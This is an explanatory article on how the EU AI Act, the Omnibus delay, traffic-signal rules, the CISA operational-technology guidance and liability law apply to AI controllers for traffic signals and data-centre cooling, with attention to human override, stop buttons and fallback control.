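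Different rules apply to a manufacturer that builds a learned controller into a chiller. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and left it to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

### Override, stopping and the division of duties

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

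To halt safely, these controllers have to hand over control, so the stop button should start the fallback controller. At a junction, it should do this after the clearance times have elapsed. Simply cutting power to a cooling program that drives the fans directly could leave them at a low speed, and freezing a signal on green would hold the cross street at red.

Article 14 qualifies these abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require a person to approve each command. It also does not seem to require that operators be able to send any command, so a fixed yellow time that no operator can shorten is probably compatible with it. The article sets no response time, so a stop button could meet the wording but be useless against a fault that causes harm in two seconds.

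The supplier either builds the oversight measures into the product or specifies measures for the operator, whom the Act calls the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the operator's own duties:

| Duty | What it means at a junction or cooling plant |
|---|---|
| Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | The night shift can leave AI mode without calling a manager |
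| Follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system | Staff know which alarms the supplier expects them to watch |
| Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and tell the supplier and the authorities | The fallback controller can run the site for weeks |
| Report serious incidents immediately | Somebody on each shift knows whom to call |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | A log from July may be gone by February |
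| If a public authority, use only registered systems | A city checks the register before it buys |

Six months of logs is too little for a plant whose behaviour changes with the seasons. An operator who wants to compare one summer with the next needs to keep logs for well over a year.

A city that trains its own controller is both supplier and operator. An operator can also become the supplier by changing a product's purpose, for example by using an energy optimiser as the main protection against overheating. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the original supplier must then provide technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Buyers should look for that clause before they adapt a product.

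### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. One reason was a lack of harmonised standards, detailed technical rules that suppliers can follow so that their products are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

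A controller in service at a private data centre before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include most city traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

Daily retraining makes the first rule hard to apply. The Act allows a supplier to plan for later learning when it first assesses a product's compliance, so that the planned changes do not count as a substantial modification. An older controller never had such an assessment, and no court appears to have decided whether a year of retraining amounts to a significant change in its design.

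### Rules that apply with or without AI

In the United States, federal regulations make the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices the national standard for signals on public roads, and states adopt it or a version that substantially conforms to it. The manual makes the public agency in charge of a road responsible for operating its signals. A city can hire a supplier to choose the timings, but the city remains responsible. The manual also forbids changing the length of the yellow light from cycle to cycle within one timing plan, so a controller that learned to do this would break the rule even if it reduced crashes.

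Equipment standards such as NEMA's are voluntary until a purchaser or a state makes them compulsory, as Ohio does for some controller functions through its purchasing specification. A city that buys a learned controller should state in the contract which standard the cabinet and monitor must meet, and require that the new program cannot change their settings.

In Germany, section 37 of the road traffic regulations fixes the order of the lights as green, yellow, red, red with yellow, then green again. American signals have no red-with-yellow stage. The German national signal guidelines, called RiLSA, use a three-second yellow at 50 km/h, whereas the American formula gives 3.3 seconds at that speed on a level road. A supplier that takes a product from one country to another therefore has to replace all the fixed times and retest any policy trained with the old ones.

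Cooling plants have no equivalent public rules on temperature. The main obligations usually come from service contracts, in which an operator promises its tenants a temperature range and a level of availability. If the operator fails to meet either, it typically owes the tenant a credit against the rent, and the contract often excludes liability for the tenant's lost profits.

Even a small credit to tenants can exceed the money saved on energy. Zhan and colleagues' controller saved about 6 kW in a room whose servers drew 580 kW. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $440 a month. If tenants pay $150 per kilowatt a month, the room earns $87,000 a month, and a credit of one day's rent for a single breach would be $2,900, more than six months of savings. An operator should agree with tenants which thermometers count and how long a reading must stay above the limit before a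 credit is due. A supplier who is paid a share of the savings should also bear a share of the credits.

### Guidance for operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duties. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in total. Operational technology means the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The guidance covers building management systems, and its definition of safety mentions the automated flow of vehicle traffic.

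The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in decisions. They warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Read strictly, the advice would rule out closed-loop cooling controllers, which issue too many commands for staff to approve. For some systems, the agencies also suggest a more practical arrangement, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state trigger human involvement. A learned controller that runs alone within narrow limits and calls an operator when it leaves them would fit that advice.

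The agencies are firmer about fallback. They say that every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators should set thresholds for doing so. Staff should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover failures of the AI system, including how to bypass or replace it. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Traffic-R1 is a small language model, so this advice supports the Chinese authority's decision to have staff approve the model's plans.

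Several recommendations could become terms of a purchase contract. The operator should control when AI features are switched off, and should ask whether the product works without a constant link to the supplier's cloud. The supplier should disclose any sign that the program can take inappropriate action. These terms bind both parties once they sign, even though the guidance itself is not binding. A court could also treat widely published advice as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

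### Who answers for harm

No court appears to have decided who is liable when a learned controller for signals or cooling causes harm. The table shows the likely starting points under ordinary rules, which differ between countries.

| What happened | On the street | In a data centre | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller acted | Road authority; supplier if the product was defective | Operator, up to the limits in the tenant's contract, with a possible claim against the supplier | Whether approving a program counts as approving each timing it chooses |
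| An operator overrode it | The operator's employer, if the override was careless | The same, within the contract's limits | How much blame a misleading display shifts to the supplier |
| An operator failed to override it | The employer, if staff had a warning and enough time | The same, within the contract's limits | How closely staff must watch a system that rarely fails |

Two older cases show how far countries differ on liability when the signals themselves are at fault. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), New York's highest court refused to hold Buffalo liable for a clearance interval that the injured parties considered too short. The city had studied the junction, and the court would not let a jury second-guess a reasonable plan. It added that a city must keep reviewing its plan in light of experience. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an authority in North Rhine-Westphalia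 could owe compensation, without proof that anybody had been careless, after its signals showed green to conflicting streams of traffic. The claim relied on a state statute, so the ruling doesn't settle the law for all of Germany.

Under the New York approach, an engineer's calculated yellow time should keep its legal protection after a city installs a learned controller. Protection for the green times is less certain, because no engineer chose each one. A city would have a better defence if its engineers had approved the permitted range, tested the program within it and reviewed the logs regularly. A record of repeated overrides that nobody investigated would weaken that defence.

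The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes suppliers easier to sue. It treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. An injured driver would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. The directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a data centre with damaged servers would normally have to rely on its contract.

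Under the directive, a supplier whose defective controller contributes to a crash owes the injured person full compensation, even if an operator's failure to override the controller also contributed. The supplier may be able to recover part of that compensation from the operator's employer.

How liability is divided between the supplier and the operator will depend largely on whether staff had a realistic chance to act. An employee who ignores a clear alarm for ten minutes is in a much weaker position than one who had two seconds to respond. Some suppliers may try to shift the risk with a clause that requires staff to supervise the controller at all times. An operator should accept such a clause only for faults that staff have managed to stop in drills, and the contract should make the supplier responsible for detecting faster faults automatically.
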